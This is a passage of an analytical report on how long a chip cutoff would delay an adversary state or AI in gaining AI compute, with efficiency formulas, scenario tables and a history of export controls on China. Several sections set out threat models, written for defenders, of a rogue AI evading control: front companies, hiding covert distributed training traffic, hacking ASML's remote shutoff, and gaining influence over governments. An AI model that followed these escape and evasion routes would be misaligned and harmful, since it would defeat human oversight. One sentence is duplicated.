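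The defenders' advantage helps little if a model of a certain quality is enough to cause a disaster. For example, Pilz and colleagues write that even defenders with a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. They also note that AlphaFold, an early protein predictor, took only 10^20 FLOP to train, about a thousandth as much as the language model GPT-3.

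For a dangerous model that does need a large training run, the defender wants to know how soon the adversary could train it:

years until the model is within reach = ln(F/M) / ln a

F is the training compute the dangerous model would need on the day of the cutoff, and M is the largest training run the adversary can perform. The formula doesn't include anyone else's compute.

Suppose the dangerous model needs 3 × 10^28 FLOP at first (an invented figure). The full stock of 1 million H100-equivalents can perform a tenth of that in 90 days, and a cluster of 10,000 can perform a thousandth.

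| Yearly efficiency gain | Full stock of 1 million | Cluster of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 16×, catching up | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60×, catching up | 7 months | 1.7 years |

The last two rows apply only after someone else has trained such a model. A defender that builds one to study the danger may therefore shorten the time it has to prepare, especially if the adversary can copy the model's outputs.

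The figures in the last column are also less certain than they look. Ho and colleagues caution that their 2024 study offers no compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones, even with every modern improvement. Some methods that work well in large training runs do little in small ones.

The cutoff does delay the adversary here, because it stops M from growing. Without it, the adversary's largest run would grow 2.5-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the adversary could train the dangerous model after 2.1 years with the cutoff and 1.1 years without it. If efficiency grows 16-fold a year, the cutoff delays the model by only about two and a half months.

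As the required compute falls, enforcement also gets harder. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden chips to fail before controls on new chips do. A secret fab could also eventually become feasible, since it would need to make fewer and less complex chips. They think a covert fab would still be easier to find than the small computing sites it supplied.

Barnett argues that if algorithms became so efficient that a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits based on compute would probably become unworkable. He therefore favors restricting some research on algorithms as well as hardware. Such restrictions would be hard to verify because a state could conceal a research program.

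### Whether an AI could improve itself without new chips

So far the calculation has assumed that algorithms become more efficient at a steady rate. An AI that could do AI research might speed up this progress. Better algorithms would let the AI run more copies of itself on the same chips, and those copies would find further improvements. Researchers call a runaway version of this loop a software intelligence explosion.

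Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research, r. Each doubling of the total research ever done multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, efficiency grows faster than total research, so each doubling of research takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

For example, suppose the first doubling takes six months and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to efficiency. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the first ten doublings take about three years. If r is 0.8, each takes 15% more time than the one before, and the first ten doublings take about ten years.

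Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who analyzed the possibility of such an explosion in 2025, point out that these estimates assume efficiency gains of only about 3× a year. If the true rate is 10×, r would roughly double, because it is proportional to the logarithm of the gain.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses figures that put r at 1.07, close to the threshold of 1. This is yearly growth in efficiency (0.92 on a logarithmic scale) divided by yearly growth in research staff (0.86 on the same scale, or about 2.4-fold). The efficiency figure combines several uncertain estimates, so the true value of r could easily be below 1.

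### Whether experiments would hold it back

The main objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need chips. Many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones. A million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting if they had no chips to run their experiments on.

Dean expects a leading company with automated research to use about 35% of its compute for experiments and 5–10% to run the AI researchers. If the adversary used 6% of its million H100-equivalents for AI researchers, it could run about 120,000 copies under the earlier assumptions. Another 35%, or 350,000 H100-equivalents, would go to experiments, which is about three per copy. The cutoff would prevent the adversary from adding compute, while its competitors could add more every year.

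How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. More careful analysis might let a researcher get the same information from fewer or smaller tests. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high when one input easily replaces another. If research labor L and experiment compute K matter equally at the start, a standard formula for research output is:

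output = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table holds experiment compute fixed and shows how much faster research would go with more labor.

| Increase in research labor | Labor replaces compute easily (σ = 2) | Labor and compute need each other (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.3× faster | 1.8× faster |
| 1,000× | 266× faster | 2.0× faster |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI developers. In their basic model, labor and compute replace each other easily. But when they accounted for experiments having to grow with the size of the leading models, they found that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. The same data therefore support both columns of the table, and whether a cutoff would hold back a self-improving AI depends on which column is right.

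Some algorithmic gains depend on scale, which is another reason to expect compute to be a bottleneck. If much of the past gain came from larger training runs, estimates of r overstate researchers' contribution. However, Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. An adversary could keep improving its data using the chips it already has.

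According to that analysis, compute would probably be a strong bottleneck, but there is still about a 15% chance of something like a 100,000-fold gain in a single year once AI research is automated. The 15% figure is one person's informal guess. If it is roughly right, a defender facing an AI that can do research must allow for a substantial chance that a chip cutoff would make almost no difference.

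### Training one model across scattered clusters

An adversary with scattered clusters can't simply train one large model across all of them, because in ordinary training the chips exchange results after every step, and a step may take only seconds.

Newer methods reduce the number of exchanges:

1. Each cluster starts with a full copy of the model.
2. It trains that copy on its own share of the data for several hundred steps.
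3. The clusters send each other the changes they have made and average them.
4. They all start the next round from the same updated model.

Suppose a round of changes takes up 1 terabyte, a step takes 10 seconds, and each cluster has a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Sending the changes takes about 13 minutes. The clusters would spend 99% of their time waiting if they did this after every step, but 14% if they did it after every 500 steps. Over a 50-megabit home connection, each exchange would take almost two days.

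Averaging also wastes some work, because the clusters partly learn the same things. If a thousand clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents achieved half the efficiency of a single site (an assumption), together they could perform the equivalent of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, compared with 3 × 10^24 for one cluster alone. If algorithms became 3× more efficient each year, pooling the clusters would cut the wait before they could train the earlier example of a 3 × 10^28 FLOP model from 8.4 years to 2.7.

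Generating training data and running experiments on small models are easier to spread across clusters, because the clusters mostly exchange text and results, so slow connections are enough. Dean expects a leading company to use about a fifth of its compute to generate data.

Each cluster still needs enough memory to train a full copy of the model, and training takes several times as much memory as running the model. A cluster of 1,000 H100s has 80 terabytes, which is probably enough for a model with 1 terabyte of weights, but the 8 terabytes in a cluster of 100 are probably too little. For this reason, Barnett suggests that an international agreement could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters.

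He also suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers. In the example, each cluster would upload about 15 terabytes a day in regular bursts. A capable adversary could smooth out the traffic or disguise it as backups, so Barnett expects governments might also need intelligence agencies to find such operations.

### The running example after two years

The full calculation combines the earlier adjustments with better algorithms. The adversary starts with 1 million H100-equivalents and has a chip industry like China's. Each year it loses 9% of its chips to failures, obtains 300,000 H100-equivalents through leaks and makes another 500,000 with older technology. Everyone else starts with 19 million H100-equivalents, and their physical compute grows 2.5-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency triples every year for everyone, including the adversary.

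| Position after two years | Adversary's physical compute | Adversary's effective compute | Share of the world's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect cutoff | 0.83 million | 7.5 million | 0.7% |
| With leaks | 1.40 million | 13 million | 1.2% |
| With leaks and its own production | 2.36 million | 21 million | 1.9% |
| No cutoff | 6.25 million | 56 million | 5% |

The realistic cutoff leaves the adversary with less than 40% of the effective compute it would otherwise have had, but still 21 times what it had on the day of the cutoff. Better algorithms account for a factor of nine, and additional chips for a factor of 2.4.

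The next table starts from the third row and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Values tried | Adversary's effective compute | Adversary's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly efficiency gain, equal for everyone | 2× to 10× | 9 to 236 million | 1.9% throughout |
| Its own yearly production | 0 to 880,000 | 13 to 28 million | 1.2% to 2.5% |
| Yearly leak | 0 to 600,000 | 16 to 26 million | 1.5% to 2.4% |
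| Yearly chip failures | 20% to 3% | 19 to 23 million | 1.7% to 2.1% |
| Yearly growth of everyone else's compute | 3.3× to 1.7× | 21 million throughout | 1.1% to 4.1% |

The efficiency gain affects the adversary's absolute capability far more than any other variable, changing it by a factor of 25 across the values tried. Epoch AI's range extends beyond those values, to 50× a year. If all sides benefit equally from better algorithms, the adversary's share depends most on how fast everyone else's compute grows.

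The cutoff's effect can also be measured as a delay. Without the cutoff, the adversary's effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year (2.5 × 3), so it would reach 21 million after about 18 months. After two years, the cutoff has therefore set the adversary back by six months. A perfect cutoff would have set it back by a year. If algorithms became 10× more efficient each year instead of 3×, the realistic cutoff would delay the adversary by less than four months. At the original 3×, the delay grows to about 14 months after four years if leaks and production stay constant.

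Unequal access to algorithms could outweigh the control of chips. If the adversary improved its algorithmic efficiency 6-fold a year while everyone else improved 3-fold, its share after two years would be 7.3%, above the 5% it started with. If defenders kept enough of their methods secret to limit the adversary to a 2-fold yearly gain, its share would be 0.9%. Such secrecy would reduce its share more than shutting down all its domestic chip production would.

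## Judging whether the adversary could seize or rebuild chip production

The calculations so far assume that the adversary never gains control of the plants that supply everyone else. It could try to get around a cutoff by posing as an ordinary customer, taking over existing plants, or building its own. A state could use its army, industry and companies abroad to do this, while an AI without territory would have to buy or steal what it needs, or persuade people to help.

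### Buying chips in disguise

A disguised buyer needs a company with legal owners, a bank account, a believable business and a building to put the chips in. A state can arrange this through firms in other countries. An AI would need people to sign contracts and receive deliveries, but they wouldn't have to know who they were working for. It could hire staff remotely, run a real cloud business and keep part of the computing capacity for itself.

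At the prices in the Supermicro case, 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $1.8 billion. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, from 20 million to 50 million, this purchase would be about 0.3% of the 30 million added. In the running example, buying this many chips every year through a front company would roughly replace the ones that fail.

A disguise can work even at the fab, as Huawei showed when it obtained TSMC's dies through intermediaries.

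Suppliers have commercial reasons to check where chips go. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that customers' forecasts add up to more than real demand, so TSMC checks the progress of AI data centers, including their buildings, locations and racks, to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. These checks might expose a buyer that hoards chips, but they would probably miss one that installs them in a real data center and uses them for a hidden purpose.

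The chip shortage is a better safeguard for now. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, report that they asked every specialist cloud company they knew for a small cluster and found everything taken. They expect TSMC to fall short of demand for the next two years, so a company that wants more 3 nm wafers has to get them from another customer's allocation. TSMC also works with its customers at least two to three years ahead, according to SemiWiki, an industry website, so an unknown company with a large, urgent order would attract attention.

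An adversary that took over an established customer would inherit its place in the queue. Defenders therefore need to know who controls a buyer, which they can't learn from the company's name and history. The queue will also become a weaker safeguard if supply catches up with demand.

### What a captured fab still needs

Only a state could occupy a fab by force. An AI that broke into the plant's computers might be able to stop production, but it could keep the plant running for its own benefit only if the staff, suppliers and shippers went on working without noticing. Its best chance of controlling a fab is probably to gain influence over the company that runs it or the government that protects it.

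An army that captured a fab intact would have the buildings and machines but would lose most of the supplies, support and staff needed to run them. *The Silicon Leash*, an essay on why a superintelligent AI would depend on people, lists some of a fab's daily needs: 2 to 10 million gallons of ultrapure water, uninterrupted power, and hundreds of specialty chemicals from dozens of countries. The machines also need spare parts and software updates from their makers, and many technicians, who would be unlikely to stay in Taiwan after an invasion, as Evertiq's *ASML* points out.

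Knowledge of how to run the process may be the hardest part to capture. *The Silicon Leash* cites analysts' estimates that over 90% of TSMC's 3 nm chips work, compared with about half of Samsung's, although both companies use ASML's machines. Neither company publishes its yields. If the estimates are roughly right, a rich and experienced company has failed for years to match TSMC with the same equipment, and a captor without TSMC's engineers would probably do worse.

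The same essay gives an example of a supply chain that was more resilient than it appeared. Ukraine made about half of the world's chip-grade neon, which DUV lasers use, and its two main suppliers stopped work in March 2022. The industry avoided a shortage by using stockpiles and recycling. A captured fab would be much worse off because it would lose many inputs at once, but it might keep running for a while after deliveries stopped.

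The chips and memory already inside the plants could matter more than future production. New supply of 30 million H100-equivalents a year is 2.5 million a month. If the captors found a month's worth of processors with enough HBM to match, and managed to package them, they would gain two and a half times the adversary's original stock in the running example, or nearly three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. Memory would probably limit them, since most HBM comes from South Korea and new deliveries would stop. A plan to deny Taiwan's fabs to an invader should therefore cover stored chips and memory as well as the machines.

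### Whether ASML and TSMC can disable the machines remotely

In May 2024, Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* reported that the two companies could disable their most advanced machines if China invaded Taiwan. According to Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, which carried the same report, ASML had reassured Dutch government officials about this ability when they asked. TechCentral's version adds that the shutoff applies to EUV machines and works through the regular servicing and updates they need.

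All of this rests on unnamed sources, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Many outlets have repeated the story, but all relied on Bloomberg, so their reports don't confirm it.

A dispute in 2026 revealed more about how closely ASML monitors its machines. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told the company he was concerned that an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML replied in a document, described in Jacobs's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, that 314 EUV machines were in use and 26 were retired, none of them in China. ASML also said that it automatically detects any loss of connection and that customers can't move a machine without its help. American officials have published no evidence for their suspicion. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that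 many industry experts think it highly unlikely that a whole machine reached China, though some think related components could have got through.

Disabling a machine requires more than monitoring it, and public reports do not describe how the shutoff works. If a machine needs regular permission from ASML to keep running, cutting the network would only speed up the shutdown. But an invader could prevent the shutdown by cutting the network first if the machine runs until ASML sends a command to stop. It is also not publicly known whether skilled engineers could undo the shutoff or who has the authority to order it.

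A remote switch also creates a risk for defenders, because an AI that broke into ASML's systems might use the switch to stop the machines that supply everyone else. Defenders should treat remote disabling as a likely but not certain obstacle to an invader.

### Destroying the plants instead

A state that can't use Taiwan's fabs might still gain by destroying them, which missiles could do without an invasion. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (January 2026) argues that if the United States alone had AI powerful enough to give it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board".

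The earlier calculations show why an adversary could be tempted to destroy Taiwan's fabs. In the running example, an adversary with production like Huawei's loses most of its share of the world's compute under a selective cutoff, but would reach about a fifth of the world's compute in five years if everyone else's production stopped. Destroying Taiwan's fabs would have a smaller effect, because Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign plants would keep producing.

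Stratechery concludes that China should be able to buy American chips and order from TSMC directly, so that it has a reason to leave the fabs alone, but should not get chipmaking machines. This policy would give up most of the benefit of a chip cutoff. China also has other reasons to avoid a war, so access to chips may restrain it only a little more. Still, a successful cutoff would make an attack on the fabs more attractive, and a defender should weigh that risk against the cutoff's benefits.

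### How far production has moved from Taiwan

TSMC is building advanced fabs in the United States and Japan. The table combines three reports from July and October 2026: Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), and 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (2026).

| Fab | State of the work | Start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first (4 nm) | Increasing output | Already producing |
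| Arizona, second | Building finished, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third | Machines due from September 2027 | 2028 at the earliest |
| Arizona, fourth | Site preparation | No date |
| Japan, second (3 nm) | On schedule | 2028 |

TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* estimates that the site could eventually have ten fabs and two packaging plants. The company has given no schedule for the latest $100 billion, and building in the United States costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan, according to RecentlyHeard's *TSMC Is Accelerating Arizona Fab Buildout To Capitalize On AI Demand* (2026).

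Taiwan will remain the center of production for years. 周 counts 13 new plants there and only five or six abroad. DonanımHaber's *TSMC, ABD'deki 165 milyar dolarlık yatırımını büyütecek* reports that TSMC will keep developing its newest processes in Taiwan, where its researchers work closely with the fabs. In January 2026, chips made in Arizona still went to Taiwan for packaging and testing, according to Stratechery. Until Arizona has its own packaging plants, losing Taiwan would disrupt the supply of American-made AI chips too.

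Moving some chip production out of Taiwan makes an invasion there less damaging. Suppose, using invented figures, that Taiwan has 90% of the world's advanced capacity and a war destroys it all. Everyone else keeps the remaining 10%. If Taiwan's share had first fallen to 70%, everyone else would keep 30%, or three times as much. An attacker would gain less and so have less reason to attack.

The disadvantage is that defenders have more plants, shipments and employees to watch. But a dozen huge fabs in the United States and Japan are easy to find, and a cutoff already needs both governments' cooperation. The move probably helps defenders against a foreign state. It would help less against an AI with influence over the American government, because that government could take control of a complete supply chain in Arizona.

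Who runs the new plants may matter as much as where they are. Tesla and SpaceX are planning a chip plant in Texas called Terafab, and 周 reports that TSMC is discussing a partnership but insists on operating the plant itself. SpaceX also owns a leading AI developer. If such a developer ran its own advanced fab, a government could no longer limit its compute just by telling Nvidia and TSMC to stop selling to it.

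### How long EUV took to develop

To rebuild advanced production without ASML, an adversary would need its own EUV machines or something equally good. Researchers began working on EUV in the 1980s, and ASML started in 1984 as a small company backed by Philips. According to Blaze Media's *It's not the next Jason Bourne flick*, ASML gained access to American EUV research by buying Silicon Valley Group in 2001 and brought the light source in-house by buying Cymer in 2013. The first commercial electronics made with EUV appeared in 2019 (VerWey, 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*).

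Much of the difficulty came from using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even a very good mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so after ten mirrors less than 3% is left (0.7^10). The source therefore has to be extremely bright. It fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and hits each one with a laser, turning the tin into a plasma that emits EUV.

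*The Silicon Leash* puts the cost to ASML at over €6 billion over 17 years, plus $5.4 billion from Intel, TSMC and Samsung. Blaze Media puts the three customers' contribution at €1.38 billion. The larger figure probably includes the ASML shares they bought at the same time.

An adversary would need more than money to copy ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. ASML reportedly makes only 15% of it in-house, according to CSET's *Key Takeaways for "Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography"*, so the adversary would also have to replace the suppliers. According to TechSpot, only Zeiss can make the mirrors. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, argue that taking apart a complete machine could speed up work on components and reveal some design choices. It would not supply the experience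 of making thousands of processes work together, the relationships with suppliers, or the ability to maintain the machine.

Copying can be faster than inventing. Soon after the Dutch government blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China in November 2019, CSET's *The Chip-Making Machine at the Center of Chinese Dual-Use Concerns* gave China "little chance" of building one in the foreseeable future. About six years later, China had a prototype, though it had not yet made a working chip.

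### How long rebuilding would take

*The Silicon Leash* claims that a superintelligent AI would depend on the human-run chip supply chain for at least 10 to 20 years. Its notes cite sources for parts of that estimate: 17 years to develop EUV, 3 to 5 years to build a fab, and 7 to 10 years to build a rare-earth processing plant outside China. The essay does not combine these figures into a total.

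Adding them up would be wrong, because an adversary could do much of the work at the same time. A better estimate is:

rebuilding time = longest of (fab, machines, materials) + time to raise output

According to TSMC's chief executive, a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production (SemiWiki). The table uses his figures and assumes that the adversary already has the materials, as China largely does.

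| Adversary's position | Longest preparation | Raising output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has EUV machines and suppliers' support | 2–3 years | 1–2 years | 3–5 years |
| Copies EUV in 8 years (an assumption) | 8 years | 1–2 years | 9–10 years |
| Needs as long as ASML did | 17 years | 1–2 years | 18–19 years |

The essay's range therefore applies to an adversary that has to recreate EUV and needs between half and all of the time ASML took. If the adversary already has working machines, or is content with the 7 nm chips China makes today, the range does not apply.

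It does not apply to an adversary that already has working machines or is content with the 7 nm chips that China makes today.

The essay also assumes that an AI that depends on people must depend on the defenders. An AI would need the support of a large state to begin building fabs, but with that support it would have millions of people willing to build and run them. It would then be limited by how long that state needs to rebuild chip production, which for China is probably five to ten years for chips close to the leading edge.

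### Why faster engineering might not help much

These estimates assume human engineers. Suppose instead that AI could do all of the industry's office work at ten times human speed. It could plan the fab, design the equipment, analyze defects, adjust the process and train technicians much faster than people do. People who doubt that this would greatly speed up chipmaking point to the physical work that remains:

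1. The fab needs lithography machines, which have lead times of 12 to 18 months. Suppliers have to grind the optics, and ASML has to assemble, test and install each machine.
2. Builders have to pour concrete and wait about a month for it to reach full strength. They can't install equipment until the building is ready, and some faults appear only after weeks or months of operation.
3. Engineers have to run real wafers to find out why chips fail. A change at one step can cause a defect hundreds of steps later, and no simulation captures all of these interactions. Each wafer takes months.
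4. Robots would add little inside the fab, because automated systems already move and process the wafers. People mainly do maintenance and repairs, and new technicians can learn the basics in a few months.

A calculation shows how much the third point matters. Suppose a wafer spends 3.5 months in the fab, engineers then take a month to analyze it and plan changes, and a new process needs six of these rounds. Developing the process would take 27 months. If the engineers worked ten times as fast, each round would take 3.6 months instead of 4.5, and the total would fall to about 22 months.

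One engineer in the industry informally guesses that AI would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from a projected 14% a year to 17% or 18%. After five years, capacity would be only 14–19% higher than without AI. The guess applies to an industry whose suppliers cooperate. An adversary without those suppliers would have more to build, though it could also accept yields too low for a commercial company to survive.

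### The case for a much faster build-up

If AI also chose better experiments and learned enough from each wafer to finish in three rounds instead of six, the work would take 11 months instead of 27. Nobody has shown that AI can do this for a new manufacturing process, but the time each round physically takes doesn't rule it out.

Besides replacing technicians, robots could build the factories that make lenses, lasers, chemicals and more robots. Slow steps such as polishing a mirror might still take months. That would delay the first items but wouldn't limit how many an industry could make in parallel, since ten workshops would produce ten times as many mirrors as one in the same time.

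*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes how such gains could lead to further gains. Besides improving its own software, AI could take over the research and design work of companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, making each new chip more powerful. It could also direct robots to build more fabs and chips. In both cases, the additional compute would run more AI, which would do more of the same work. Better designs would arrive sooner than chips from new fabs, because existing fabs can produce them after some changes to the equipment.

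If chip production capacity grows 14% a year, it doubles every 5.3 years and reaches 3.7 times its starting level after ten. If robots could double the whole supply chain every year, including the machines and the robots themselves, capacity would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. The yearly doubling is an invented figure, but the comparison shows how strongly growth depends on whether AI can expand the suppliers as well as the fabs.

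A new kind of lithography might remove the need for EUV. Electron beams can already draw finer lines than EUV light can print, but they write one spot at a time. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 7 × 10^14 spots measuring 10 nm on each side. A beam writing 100 million spots a second would need 82 days for a single layer.

Many electron beams might be enough for an adversary that needed only a modest number of chips. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 H100-equivalents at 7 nm would require 8,700 wafers. If each wafer had 20 critical layers, one beam would need about 39,000 years to pattern them all, but 100,000 beams would need about five months. The main difficulty is that electrons repel each other, so packing more of them together blurs the pattern. Barnett points out that new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature, which makes a quick solution less likely, though human researchers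 did all of that work.

An AI in rented data centers could design better chips or lithography machines, but it would need someone else's factory to make them. A state with a large industrial base could supply the factories, land, power and workers. The greatest threat to a long chip cutoff is therefore a capable AI doing the engineering for such a state.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

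If better AI tools closed most of the yield gap between Samsung's fabs and TSMC's within a year or two, that would show that AI can relearn from data much of the knowledge in engineers' heads. Engineers could also have an AI predict the yield of a new process before they run any wafers, then compare its prediction with the result. Repeatedly accurate predictions would weaken the claim that only physical trials can reveal a process's problems.

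ASML's output would show whether AI can increase suppliers' capacity. The company has made only 340 EUV machines in its history. If its yearly production tripled within two years, the shortage of specialized parts would seem more like an organizational problem than a physical limit. A robot that could service an EUV machine as reliably as a trained technician would also support the view that chip production could expand quickly.

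*The Silicon Leash* cites figures of about 19 months to complete a fab in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Physical steps such as hardening concrete should take about as long in both places, so permits, labor and experience must account for much of the difference. AI or a determined government might reduce those delays, but the Taiwanese figure suggests that well over a year of work would remain.

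So far, there is no sign that TSMC's schedules are getting shorter. Wei said in July 2026 that developing a technology such as A14, the node after 2 nm, and bringing it to full production now takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". He had a reason to stress the difficulty, because TSMC benefits if customers believe that rivals can't catch up quickly. A14 is also a weak test of whether AI can speed up development, because TSMC began work on it before AI could do much engineering. Volume production of A14 is due in 2028, and later nodes will be the first that capable AI could work on from the start.

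## Checking the estimate against export controls on China

The United States and its allies have restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking machines since 2019. These controls are the closest any government has come to a chip cutoff, so China's experience is the best available check on the calculations. But the cutoff has been incomplete. The United States tightened the controls in steps, companies found gaps after each step, and in late 2025 the United States loosened some of the controls.

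### From the blocked EUV sale to the rental rule

In 2019 the Dutch government blocked the sale of one EUV machine. This kept Chinese fabs from making chips at the newest nodes, but they could still buy DUV machines, and most Chinese companies could buy any AI chip on the market.

American rules first covered AI chips as a class in October 2022. As Ansari explains, they restrict chips above performance thresholds. The 2022 threshold covered only chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the result as the H800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as the H100. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link test and set thresholds for arithmetic speed alone, in total and per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, with slow arithmetic and fast memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also lists AMD's MI308X among the chips designed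 to avoid the controls.

| Date | Step | What it closed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Dutch block on an EUV machine | The newest nodes | DUV machines, AI chips |
| 2020 | Foreign direct product rule for Huawei | Huawei's direct orders at TSMC | Orders through intermediaries |
| October 2022 | US rules on AI chips and chipmaking tools | H100s, American tools for advanced fabs | H800s, Dutch and Japanese machines |
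| 2023 | Dutch limits on the best DUV machines, stricter US chip rules | H800s | H20s, many DUV machines, rented chips |
| December 2024 | US controls on HBM and more foreign-made tools | Legal HBM sales to China | Stored and smuggled HBM |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | Nvidia's main legal AI chip for China | Huawei's chips, smuggling, rented chips |
| December 2025 | US approval of H200 sales | Nothing (a loosening) | Licensed H200s |
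| June 2026 | License requirement for two Anthropic models | Foreign access to those models | Other developers' models |
| November 2026 | US rule on rented chips | Large rentals abroad | Rentals below about 750 H100s |

The H20 requirement took effect quickly. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025. When Washington later approved H200 exports to China, it required evidence that they would not reduce the chip capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

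In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export law to AI models instead of hardware. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), it told Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

By early December 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, Beijing was holding back imports anyway, and Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act.

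### China's share of the world's compute

No single data series covers the whole period, so the table combines a survey of large AI clusters, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), with the later estimates from chip sales.

| Date | China's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | About 20% | Known AI supercomputers |
| Early 2022 | About 40% | Known AI supercomputers |
| March 2025 | About 15% | Known AI supercomputers |
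| End of 2025 | Just over 5% | Officially purchased chips and Huawei's |
| End of 2025 | About 9% | The same, plus smuggled chips |
| End of 2025 | About 14% | The same, plus chips rented abroad |

The survey covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers, and its researchers aren't sure that the rise to 40% was real. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats similar data on Chinese systems as a lower bound because little information about them is public. The rental figure is even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents for what Chinese companies might be renting.

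A change of unit also accounts for part of the apparent fall in China's share during 2025. The survey calculates shares from 16-bit arithmetic, and on that measure the American systems in its data were 4.8 times as powerful as the Chinese ones. The later rows use H100-equivalents, which give more weight to fast 8-bit arithmetic, and in that unit the American systems were 7.7 times as powerful. China's share in March 2025 was therefore closer to 10% in H100-equivalents.

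Even so, the figures are good enough to show that the controls fell far short of a complete cutoff. Suppose China had received no new chips after October 2022, while everyone else's compute grew 3.3-fold a year. By the end of 2025, everyone else would have had about 46 times as much compute as in October 2022. China's share of the total would have fallen to 0.5% if it had started at 20%, or to 1.4% if it had started at 40%. Its actual share was about 9%, counting only chips inside China. To reach that share, China's stock must have grown 1.8- to 2.5-fold a year under the controls, depending on its starting share.

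China still lost somewhere between half and three quarters of the computing power it would have had if it had kept its starting share. It had roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with about 4 million if it had kept a 20% share or 8 million if it had kept 40%. In the running example, the realistic cutoff, with leaks and domestic production, left the adversary with about 60% less computing power after two years. That figure falls within China's range, which is reassuring, but the match proves little because China's starting share is so uncertain.

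The controls probably didn't cause the whole loss. American companies began spending heavily on AI chips after 2022, and Chinese developers had less money to spend. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Chinese firms would have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls.

The difference also appears at single sites. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% as many as the largest American site. Its computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so China is also using the extra electricity that older chips need for the same amount of computing.

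### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it used the index to compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. Open models lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. The lag is six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the older model.

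This compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, but it is still informative about China because Chinese companies made the leading open models in Epoch AI's data for the period. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly above Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max. That was also above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

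In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put two Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, the only skill it tested. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. When the models attacked a simulated company network, a task AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older.

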